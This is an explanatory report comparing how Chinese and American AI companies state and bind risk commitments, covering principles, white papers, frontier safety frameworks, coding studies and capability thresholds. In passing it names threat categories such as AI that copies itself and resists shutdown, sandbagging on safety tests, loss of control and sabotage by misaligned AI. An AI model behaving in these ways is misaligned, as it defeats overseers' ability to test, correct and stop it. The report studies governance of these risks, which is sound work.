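# What Chinese and American AI Companies Promise About Risk, and How Far the Promises Bind Them

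## The documents and the parts of a risk commitment

AI companies in China and the United States publish documents describing how they will manage the risks of their technology. These governance documents range from a page of general values to a detailed account of the tests a new model must pass before release. Governments in both countries regulate AI to some degree, but many of the precautions against the gravest harms, such as help with a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes human control, began in the companies' own documents.

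A risk commitment is a statement in such a document that the company will do something, or refrain from doing something, because of a named risk. An example is a promise to withhold any model that could guide a novice in making a chemical weapon. A declaration that AI should benefit humanity does not qualify, because it names neither a risk nor an action.

The main American companies are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. China has more major companies in the field. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are large internet groups that also build AI models, while DeepSeek, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax are younger firms that focus on AI models.

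Chinese and American companies tend to release their models differently. A model's weights are the files that hold what it learned in training, and a company that publishes them as open weights lets anyone download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax usually do this, Tencent often does, and Baidu and ByteDance are more selective. By January 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) already placed Chinese developers at the frontier, "especially in the open-source domain". The American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models and sell access over the internet, though OpenAI, Google and xAI have published weights for smaller or older models, and Meta for years gave away its Llama models. This difference affects what a company can promise, because it can filter answers, watch for misuse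 and withdraw a model when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when the copy is on someone else's computer.

### Kinds of document

Statements of principles are the shortest and oldest kind of document. Google published seven principles in 2018, including that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and "be built and tested for safety". Late that year, Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, as described in the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019). Baidu has four principles and ranks "safe and controllable" highest, according to a company announcement in MarTech Series' *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*.

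A white paper is longer and mixes explanation, policy argument and an account of the company's own practice. Google offered its *Responsible Development of AI* as a contribution to public discussion. Alibaba's AI governance research centre issued a white paper on generative AI in October 2023. The Alibaba paper is one of 44 company and government documents that Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, the most systematic side-by-side reading of the two countries' texts.

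A model card describes one model's abilities, limits and test results. Many companies put the same material in a technical report. Anthropic's March 2024 card for Claude 3 covers testers' attempts to draw out dangerous capabilities. The Chinese start-up Baichuan published a comparable report on its Baichuan 2 model in September 2023. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, Baichuan tested for bias and general ability but not for dangerous capabilities, and it admitted it might have missed biases that matter outside China.

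A frontier safety framework ties dangerous abilities of a company's most advanced models to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is the longest-running American example. In China, DeepSeek published such a framework on 3 December 2026.

Companies also sign joint pledges. In 2023 several American developers gave the White House voluntary commitments that included outside security testing. In May 2024 developers from several countries signed the Seoul commitments, and Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart that December. It came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute.

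### From ethical principles to release rules

In the late 2010s companies wrote mostly about ethics, in general terms. China's alliance drafted its first joint pledge in 2019. The articles in New America's *Translation* of it cover well-being, fairness, avoiding harm and systems that stay "secure/safe and controllable". Google and Tencent had published similar commitments the year before. In March 2019 Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive and a national political adviser, asked the government to lead research into AI ethics, as China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reported.

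Anthropic changed the form in September 2023 with the first version of its scaling policy. In it, Anthropic defined levels of capability, listed the protections each level required, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. The White House commitments and the Alibaba white paper date from the same year, and the two large pledges followed in 2024. Also in 2024, TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in 2025 and again in September 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published a counterpart, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023.

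Companies have also withdrawn or rewritten promises. Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second framework to show how its practices fit new legislation. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 came more than three years after Anthropic's first, and it centers on the decision to publish model weights, which Anthropic does not do.

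### Six questions to ask of a commitment

A commitment can sound firm and contain very little. Six questions help to take one apart:

- Which risk does it concern?
- At what threshold must the company act?
- What action does the company promise?
- Who decides?
- What does the company publish?
- How can the company change the promise?

In a risk commitment, a threshold is the level of ability or risk at which the company must act, and a red line is a level of risk that the company says it will never cross. The action usually involves safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, or protecting its files from theft. Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place, and the safety margin is the gap between it and the red line. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek will publish the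 weights of its most capable models only after an assessment finds a sufficient margin between residual risk and the red lines. The policy's title refers to "systemic risk", a term that EU law uses for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

The six questions have very different answers for Google's 2018 safety principle and for one clause of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The answers for OpenAI also draw on *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the current version.

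| Question | Google: safety principle | OpenAI: deployment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk? | "Unintended results that create risks of harm", of any kind | Severe harm, in areas that include biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
| What threshold? | None | A "High" level of capability, with a "Critical" level above it |
| What action? | "Appropriately cautious" design, and tests "in appropriate cases" | No deployment until the risks are "sufficiently minimized"; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
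| Who decides? | Nobody named | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| What does the company publish? | Research, best practices and teaching materials | Findings with each frontier model release |
| How can it change? | Google is willing to adapt its approach; no procedure | OpenAI calls the framework "a living document" and expects to keep updating it |

"Sufficiently" is about as vague as "appropriately", but OpenAI tied it to an event. Once a model reaches the High level, identifiable people have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can ask what they decided and why. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a duty to be appropriately cautious would probably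 not have prompted.

Even so, the clause is only as precise as its threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level for biology and chemistry could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or one that enables all of them. It also calls the High level for cyberattacks vague. That level depends on whether a model automates the work, and a model might give human attackers an enormous boost well before it can do that.

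Tencent's current principles have a related gap. They mention "setting safety red lines" across research, deployment and operation but do not specify any, so readers cannot tell whether Tencent has crossed one.

A company can also withdraw a precise promise. Google's 2018 principles listed uses it would not pursue, such as weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. The list named a harm and an action, and Google described the principles as a whole as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Nothing in the text limited Google's freedom to withdraw them. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that on 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance.

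### How a promise can bind

The World Economic Forum article on Tencent's principles places such texts at the light end of a spectrum, alongside social conventions and self-regulation, with standards, regulations and criminal law further along. This is a fair starting point, but a promise can constrain a company in more than one way, and the text often doesn't show which applies.

A promise is legally binding when a court or regulator can act on a breach. Legislators can make a voluntary practice binding by writing it into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the California and EU rules, but added that its Preparedness Framework contains internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.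 So only some of OpenAI's safety promises are backed by statute. In China, providers of certain AI services must already file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration of China, so a company that promises such an assessment may only be restating a legal obligation.

Outside checking works through reputation. When someone publishes a gap between a company's promises and its conduct, the company loses trust among customers, investors or its own staff. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models does this kind of checking by scoring developers on how much they disclose, as in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results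 for 3.6% of models* (2026). But outsiders can check only what they can see. A company that promises tests and publishes nothing may still have kept its promise, and outsiders have nothing to measure conduct against when a principle is vague.

Risk commitments can also include internal rules that give a person or body the power to block a decision, or at least question it. At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven members must approve the release of more capable models' weights. Its members come from the company's own teams, including management, legal and product, and outside experts are invited when necessary. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders and makes recommendations. Anthropic has gone further in giving powers to a body separate from its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees also elect directors to the company's board. In April 2026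 the Trust gained the power to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy updates.

It is uncertain how much such bodies can do under pressure. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wrote that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly carry out self-imposed safety promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interest. An internal rule is probably most useful in ordinary cases, where it requires someone to make and record a decision that nobody would otherwise have made.

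### Company texts as evidence about a country

Researchers also use these documents to study each country's approach to AI. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that company documents do not fully represent national policy, but include them for several reasons. Companies sit on standards bodies, testify at hearings and exchange staff with government. They publish frameworks that anticipate or respond to national rules. Their white papers can also show how they apply existing regulations in practice.

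There is good support for this in China. TC260 prepared its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the AIIA. Singer traces Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to recommendations and a joint pledge that AIIA working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced in 2019 and 2020. The pledge gave close readers in 2020 some warning of the law. Company frameworks in the United States similarly led to SB-53, though there the companies acted before the state did.

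These ties, however, make the documents harder to interpret. When a Chinese company uses the government's vocabulary, its wording may reflect official priorities more than the company's own concerns. An American framework is more likely to reflect the views of the company that wrote it, so it is weaker evidence of the US government's views.

The samples are uneven too. Of the 44 documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared, 13 came from Chinese companies and only three from American ones. The American documents were model cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the Chinese set included long white papers. The team coded 115 passages from the Chinese documents and 22 from the American ones. Some apparent differences between the countries could therefore be differences between kinds of document. The team collected the texts in April 2024, before the Seoul and AIIA pledges,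 and relied on discussion among the coders instead of formally measuring their agreement. They also caution that documents may not capture how companies carry out a policy, or the unpublished context behind it.

When a company publishes little about its safety testing, it is hard to know why. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. Digitimes relayed that report and cited experts who say that Chinese firms keep such information private to avoid eroding market confidence. One of them, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, says that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk reports partly because doing so helps them raise money. If Sun is right, how much a company publishes about safety depends a good deal on who its investors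 are and what its government prefers it to publish, so a thin record is weak evidence that the company did not test.

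## Which risks company and government documents name in each country

A company that publishes few test results may still describe many dangers in its white papers, model cards and terms of use. Two research teams have compared such texts, along with government documents, from China and the United States. They read the texts line by line and sorted what they found into categories, a method called coding. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for topics on which the two countries could hold useful talks. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, wanted a single list of risks that anyone could use to test a model. Both teams did their reading by mid-2024, and some of their findings are now out of date.

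### How the two teams sorted the texts

Siddiqui and colleagues adapted their categories from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They labelled 430 individual passages, rather than whole documents as AGORA does, and could give one passage several labels. They used eight categories of risk and 13 of governance method, including two they added themselves: the use of AI to improve safety, and "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion or self-replication.

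For each category, two authors independently graded how far the two countries' texts agreed. They worked with three grades:

- Strong: most or all of the material shows the same understanding in both countries.
- Moderate: the understandings overlap, but with important differences.
- Weak: most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

Zeng and colleagues built their risk categories from the texts of company and government policies. They used 16 policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Baidu, and eight government policies. Five of the government policies came from China, two from the EU, and one from the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. They listed every specific risk and merged those that differed only in wording. For instance, OpenAI and Google both restrict unqualified legal, medical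 and financial advice, so they share those entries. Google's policy for its open Gemma models also mentions accounting and government services, which became separate entries. This produced 314 specific risks, which the team grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

The list is less varied than its 314 entries suggest, because 42% of them come from pairing terms. The team produced 72 entries by pairing kinds of privacy violation with types of sensitive data, and another 60 by pairing discriminatory activities with protected characteristics such as race, caste and age. The level with 45 categories is better for comparisons, and the team mostly uses it too.

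The company documents in AIR 2024 are acceptable use policies and similar terms, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. A company that bans writing malware in such a policy names a risk, but it puts the duty on the user and promises little about its own conduct. Zeng and colleagues deliberately left out scaling policies and preparedness frameworks because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with binding law. Siddiqui and colleagues mention such frameworks in passing, but their sample of American company documents contains none. So neither team systematically coded the frontier safety frameworks, where American companies make their most specific promises.

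### Where the two countries agreed in 2024

Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap in every risk category except privacy. There was less agreement on what to do about the risks.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited user transparency; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Developing governance bodies and rules; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing or registration |
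| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

On user transparency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and TC260 both wanted users to have information about the system they were dealing with. Chinese rules of 2021 already required services to explain how they recommend content. NIST, China's industry ministry and CAICT all took reliability to mean that a system performs as required. These goals are easy to agree on, and the evidence for this agreement comes only from governments and their institutes, not from companies in either country.

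The moderate grade covers a wide range of cases. On interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's inner workings, American documents were more optimistic about solutions, while Chinese documents focused more on the problem. On external auditing, American companies had promised the White House they would submit to independent testing. Alibaba's white paper recommends a neutral third party to providers that can't evaluate a service themselves, which gives a capable company no particular reason to use one.

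The overlap between Chinese and American texts varies most within the "dangerous capabilities" category, which is graded "moderate" as a whole. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as quite strong. But they found limited recognition of persuasion as a danger in the Chinese texts, and only some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, which the American texts discussed much more widely.

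The paper does not discuss the weak grades for governance methods, because its purpose was to find promising topics for dialogue. This omission is unfortunate, since risk assessment, disclosure and liability largely determine whether anyone can check a promise and who pays when a company breaks it. The weak grade for disclosure is also surprising given the strong agreement on transparency. The team defines disclosure to include giving information to third parties and the general public. Perhaps both sides wanted users to know what they were dealing with, but differed over what developers should disclose to everyone else.

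### Whose views the grades compare

The sample's imbalance is larger in the passages than in the document counts. The percentages here are shares of each country's total.

| Issuer | Chinese passages | American passages |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 115 (48%) | 22 (12%) |
| Executive branch, including Communist Party bodies in China | 82 (34%) | 161 (85%) |
| Legislature | 0 | 2 (1%) |
| Others | 44 (18%) | 4 (2%) |
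| Total | 241 | 189 |

The "US view" in this study is therefore mostly that of the executive branch under Biden, whose order supplied especially many passages. American companies supplied 22 passages, about one for each of the study's 21 categories. Even the companies' 2023 pledges to the White House seem to be counted in the government row, since the three model cards account for the entire company row. Any difference the team finds between the countries may be a difference between Chinese companies and American officials.

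President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, so much of the American side of Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison is no longer policy. They acknowledge the rescission and expect continuity on technical standards and export controls, but they also note that the new administration avoided the word "safety".

The grading depends partly on judgement because its terms, such as "most" and "majority", are imprecise. It also has no formal measure of agreement between readers, so it is unclear whether another pair would have graded a category higher or lower.

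I think the choice of categories matters more.

Most of the team's eight risks are the lack of a good quality, such as reliability or transparency. This suits American government texts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that NIST's framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing specific risk types. China's framework sorts risks by where they arise, separating those inherent in models, data and systems from those in cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. None of the eight categories covers forbidden or politically sensitive content, so the grades could not record what is probably the largest difference between the two countries. The team notes that Chinese evaluations concentrate on such content.

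Chinese and American documents are hard to compare partly because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. CSET's translator explains this in a note to TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the belief, which it finds in a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that Chinese and Western views on safety are converging. It objects that Chinese AI standards put political security first. The TC260 document supports this objection but does not refute Clark. It includes one sentence telling providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but its detailed requirements center on 31 risks in training data and output, listed in an appendix, such as the promotion of ethnic hatred.

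The weak grade that Siddiqui and colleagues gave privacy also does not show that either country neglects it. Zeng and colleagues found that every company policy they read, and the rules of all three jurisdictions, named privacy violations as a risk. TC260 requires consent before a provider trains a model on personal information. Siddiqui and colleagues judged whether the two countries understood the risk in the same way, a stricter test than whether they mention it, but left China's Personal Information Protection Law out of their sample.

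### Risks that only one side names

Zeng and colleagues, who arranged the company policies into 13 sets, found that companies collectively name more kinds of risk than governments do. Of the 45 broader categories, they found 23 in Chinese rules and 23 in EU rules. For the United States, they give 16 in one place and 20 in another. They also say that seven categories are common to all three jurisdictions, but list ten. The exact totals are therefore unreliable, but the contrasts between particular risks are clear enough.

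| Risk | Government texts | Company policy sets, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | China, EU and US | 13 |
| Harassment | Not common to all three | 13 |
| Child sexual abuse content | Not common to all three | 12 |
| Unsafe operation of autonomous systems | China, EU and US | 6 |
| Unfair market practices | China, EU and US | 2 (DeepSeek and Baidu) |
| Disrupting social order | China only | 2 (DeepSeek and Baidu) |
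| Disempowering workers | US only | 0 |

Companies agree most about the risks of what a user might ask a chatbot to produce. They name the promotion of self-harm, for example, which government texts are often not detailed enough to mention. Governments pay more attention to AI that makes decisions or runs equipment, and to its effects on markets and jobs. Biden's executive order, since revoked, listed harms to workers such as undue surveillance, which no company policy covered. A risk that is missing from AI rules may still be covered by other laws, since general statutes already deal with fraud and child abuse material. The team also coded only a handful of texts.

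DeepSeek's policies covered more risk categories than any other company's. Zeng and colleagues caution against reading this as a measure of effort, because DeepSeek was the only developer in the sample offering services in China, the EU and the United States, so its policies had the most rules to reflect. They also judge that some of DeepSeek's entries, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

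The influence of law is clearest in a comparison with China's Interim Measures for generative AI services. The team found 20 categories of risk in the Measures and judged that DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of them. The exceptions were autonomous systems and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. These risks are the hardest to filter, and the companies relied on disclaimers that make users bear all the risks of using the service.

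DeepSeek's licence for its downloadable model covered much less than the terms for its online service. The team's figures for each group of risks add up to about ten of 45 categories that the licence covered in any detail. Meta, by contrast, listed more risks for its open Llama models than for its own chatbot. But it could not enforce those terms on most users of an open model, so it depended heavily on their goodwill.

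Such lists also change quickly. OpenAI's January 2024 usage policies no longer listed military uses, warfare or depictions of violence.

### Chemical and biological weapons in both sets of texts

Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons or hazardous chemicals, but in 2024 they defined the danger differently. Biden's order told officials to consider how much AI helps someone develop a weapon beyond what the internet already offers, and to weigh this against how much AI helps defenders. The order also required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but set the threshold for models trained on biological sequence data a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

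CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content. It listed them among more than 20 items, under "content security", in a subcategory for violations of laws and regulations that also included gambling and pornography. CAICT later renamed the content category, using the language of bottom lines and red lines.

The two definitions lead to different tests. In a content test, a tester might ask a model how to make a toxic gas. The model fails if it gives the recipe and passes if it refuses. A test of added help needs a comparison, so testers might set a related task for people without training, give half of them the model, and measure how much better that half does. A model that repeats a recipe from a library book would fail the content test but might give an attacker almost nothing new, while one that refuses the direct question but helps a user work out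 why an experiment failed could pass and be far more dangerous.

Different risks also need different safeguards. A company can use a filter or more refusal training to prevent forbidden answers. If a model gives attackers real help, the company may have to decide whether to release it at all, and a release is harder to reverse once the company has published the weights.

American companies base their thresholds on the added help a model gives, often called "uplift". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's capability levels for misuse in these terms. OpenAI is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The weak point of measuring uplift is the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025),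 in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider it generally sensible to measure a model's added risk, but found that some companies had begun to measure it against their competitors' models. A new model adds little risk by that measure if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one, however much harm the two could do.

Chinese texts began to address the risk that AI could help attackers make weapons, but did so unevenly. TC260's requirements of February 2024 told providers to pay attention to the use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons. This instruction appears in the general provisions, while the standard's main measure, the share of samples that pass, covers only the 31 content risks in the appendix. A draft national standard that followed in May left out long-term risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.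 Liu reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek's policy described AI as lowering the barrier to cyber and biological attacks, for instance by helping to design and develop weapons.

### What later documents overturned

Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that Chinese texts paid little attention to loss of control was incomplete even in 2024. They excluded international declarations because they were studying what each country told its domestic audience. China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm. Jeffrey Ding, a co-author of the study, recalled in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that CAICT's April 2024 benchmark also covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

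The finding is now out of date. TC260's first governance framework, issued in September 2024, included risks from the most advanced models, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in the second version, issued a year later, though the framework is not binding. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In September 2026 China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

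Officials may discuss a risk without making it a priority. CAICT's safety report of November 2025 ranked loss of control as a medium to low risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The final 2025 versions of China's first national standards on AI security still focused on current harms, as *AI Safety in China #21* noted. Chinese officials have named the gravest risks more readily in frameworks and speeches than in standards that companies must meet.

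OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, but the company dropped it from the tracked categories in 2025. DeepSeek's policy does name harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. These four areas closely match the systemic risks that *Dimensional Characterization* lists from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek may have written its list with European law in mind, which would fit the earlier finding that its policies reflect the rules of every market it serves.

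The gap in testing has narrowed too. In late 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still cited Siddiqui and colleagues for the claim that Chinese developers knew of dangerous-capability tests but had not systematically adopted them. It also cited a judgement that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations had moved closer to American practice. CAICT's testing programme had grown more than outsiders noticed. Ding had concluded that it was shrinking to tests of hallucination, or made-up answers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* corrected this after Ding found that CAICT had also assessed the risks of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

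Newer studies that code documents are often larger, but none repeats the comparison of company and government texts in both countries. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how researchers at MIT and CSET tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents, then mapped more than 950 governance documents. The collection had grown to more than 1,000 documents by April 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of them are American government texts and that the models tend to overstate how much documents cover.

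*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 federal documents and found that when they mentioned a risk, most gave it no more than a few sentences. For nearly every kind of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it met the study's standard for good coverage. The documents mentioned security and robustness more often than most social, economic and environmental risks.

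Studies that include China have mostly left companies out. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, coded government texts from China, the EU and the United States, along with technical standards, all from 2017 to 2024. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese texts, though Du calls the emphasis on it overwhelming. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites another study, of 139 policy documents, as evidence of a broad difference in philosophy between jurisdictions.

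*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria, which fills the gap that both 2024 studies left on the American side. Research on company documents has the opposite limitation, because few comparable Chinese documents existed at the time. None of the 12 frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* comes from a Chinese company.

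The intended reader also affects which risks a company names. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) classified the AI risks in annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. Three of the four main themes were dangers to the business: lawsuits and regulation, competition, and damage to reputation. The fourth was harm to society.

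## How American safety frameworks tie a risk to an action

In a frontier safety framework, a company sets rules for itself, whereas its annual reports describe dangers to investors and its usage policies set rules for customers. Under the framework, the company chooses risks and thresholds, runs tests and applies safeguards. It then judges the risk that remains, makes a decision and publishes some account of it.

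The companies revise these texts often. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. That month, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a heavily revised successor to the company's first framework. OpenAI judged its 2026 models by the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, but Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new one was coming.

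METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared 12 company frameworks, most of them American, and counted their common elements. All 12 include some arrangement for accountability and a policy on updates. Nine cover how often the company will test, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven discuss how testers should draw out a model's full ability. By METR's count, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all five elements, while xAI has only the two found in all 12. The count doesn't show how strict each halting condition is, which depends on its wording.

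### Choosing the risks and drawing the line

OpenAI applies five tests to decide which AI abilities its framework should track. The harm an ability could cause must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

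OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for dangers that do not yet meet all five tests. It includes models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that deliberately do badly in safety tests, which researchers call sandbagging. It also includes nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study that risk without classified information. Persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025, is on neither list because it does not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Because risks on the main list must be measurable, a danger can be left off if nobody knows how to test for it.

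Anthropic has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI that acts on goals its developers did not intend (misaligned AI) and is in a position to do lasting sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, but says it handles other harms through its usage policy and other work.

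| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Biological threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
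| Action at that threshold | Maintain or improve existing filters, access controls, monitoring and security | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cyber threshold | None | High: the model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: among other routes, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help |
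| Action at that threshold | None | High: as for biology, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
| Stage covered | Public release and some internal use, with published reasons for continuing development | High: mainly release. Critical: development as well |

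"Counterfactual" assistance is another term for uplift. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates are a strength because rivals' new models don't raise the bar, at least at this step, though both companies also have clauses that let competitors' conduct affect what they do later.

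The thresholds for automated research contain the most numbers. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a model's effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, so a year at double speed would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold.

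These figures are less certain than they look because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April 2026, revised it again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the second alternative does not apply if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but something else is slowing it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue instead of accelerating. This exception makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but a company could come to rely much more on AI to do its research before the threshold applies.

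### Testing for an ability

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before releasing it, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and gives that version the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

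The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group in a capabilities report. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. It then weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. A bad score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but does not trigger the safeguards by itself.

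Anthropic started with firmer rules. Its first policy specified some tests in advance and called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the dangerous level. In October 2024 it replaced these with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, which had been in the policy for a year, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

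### Safeguards and the risk that remains

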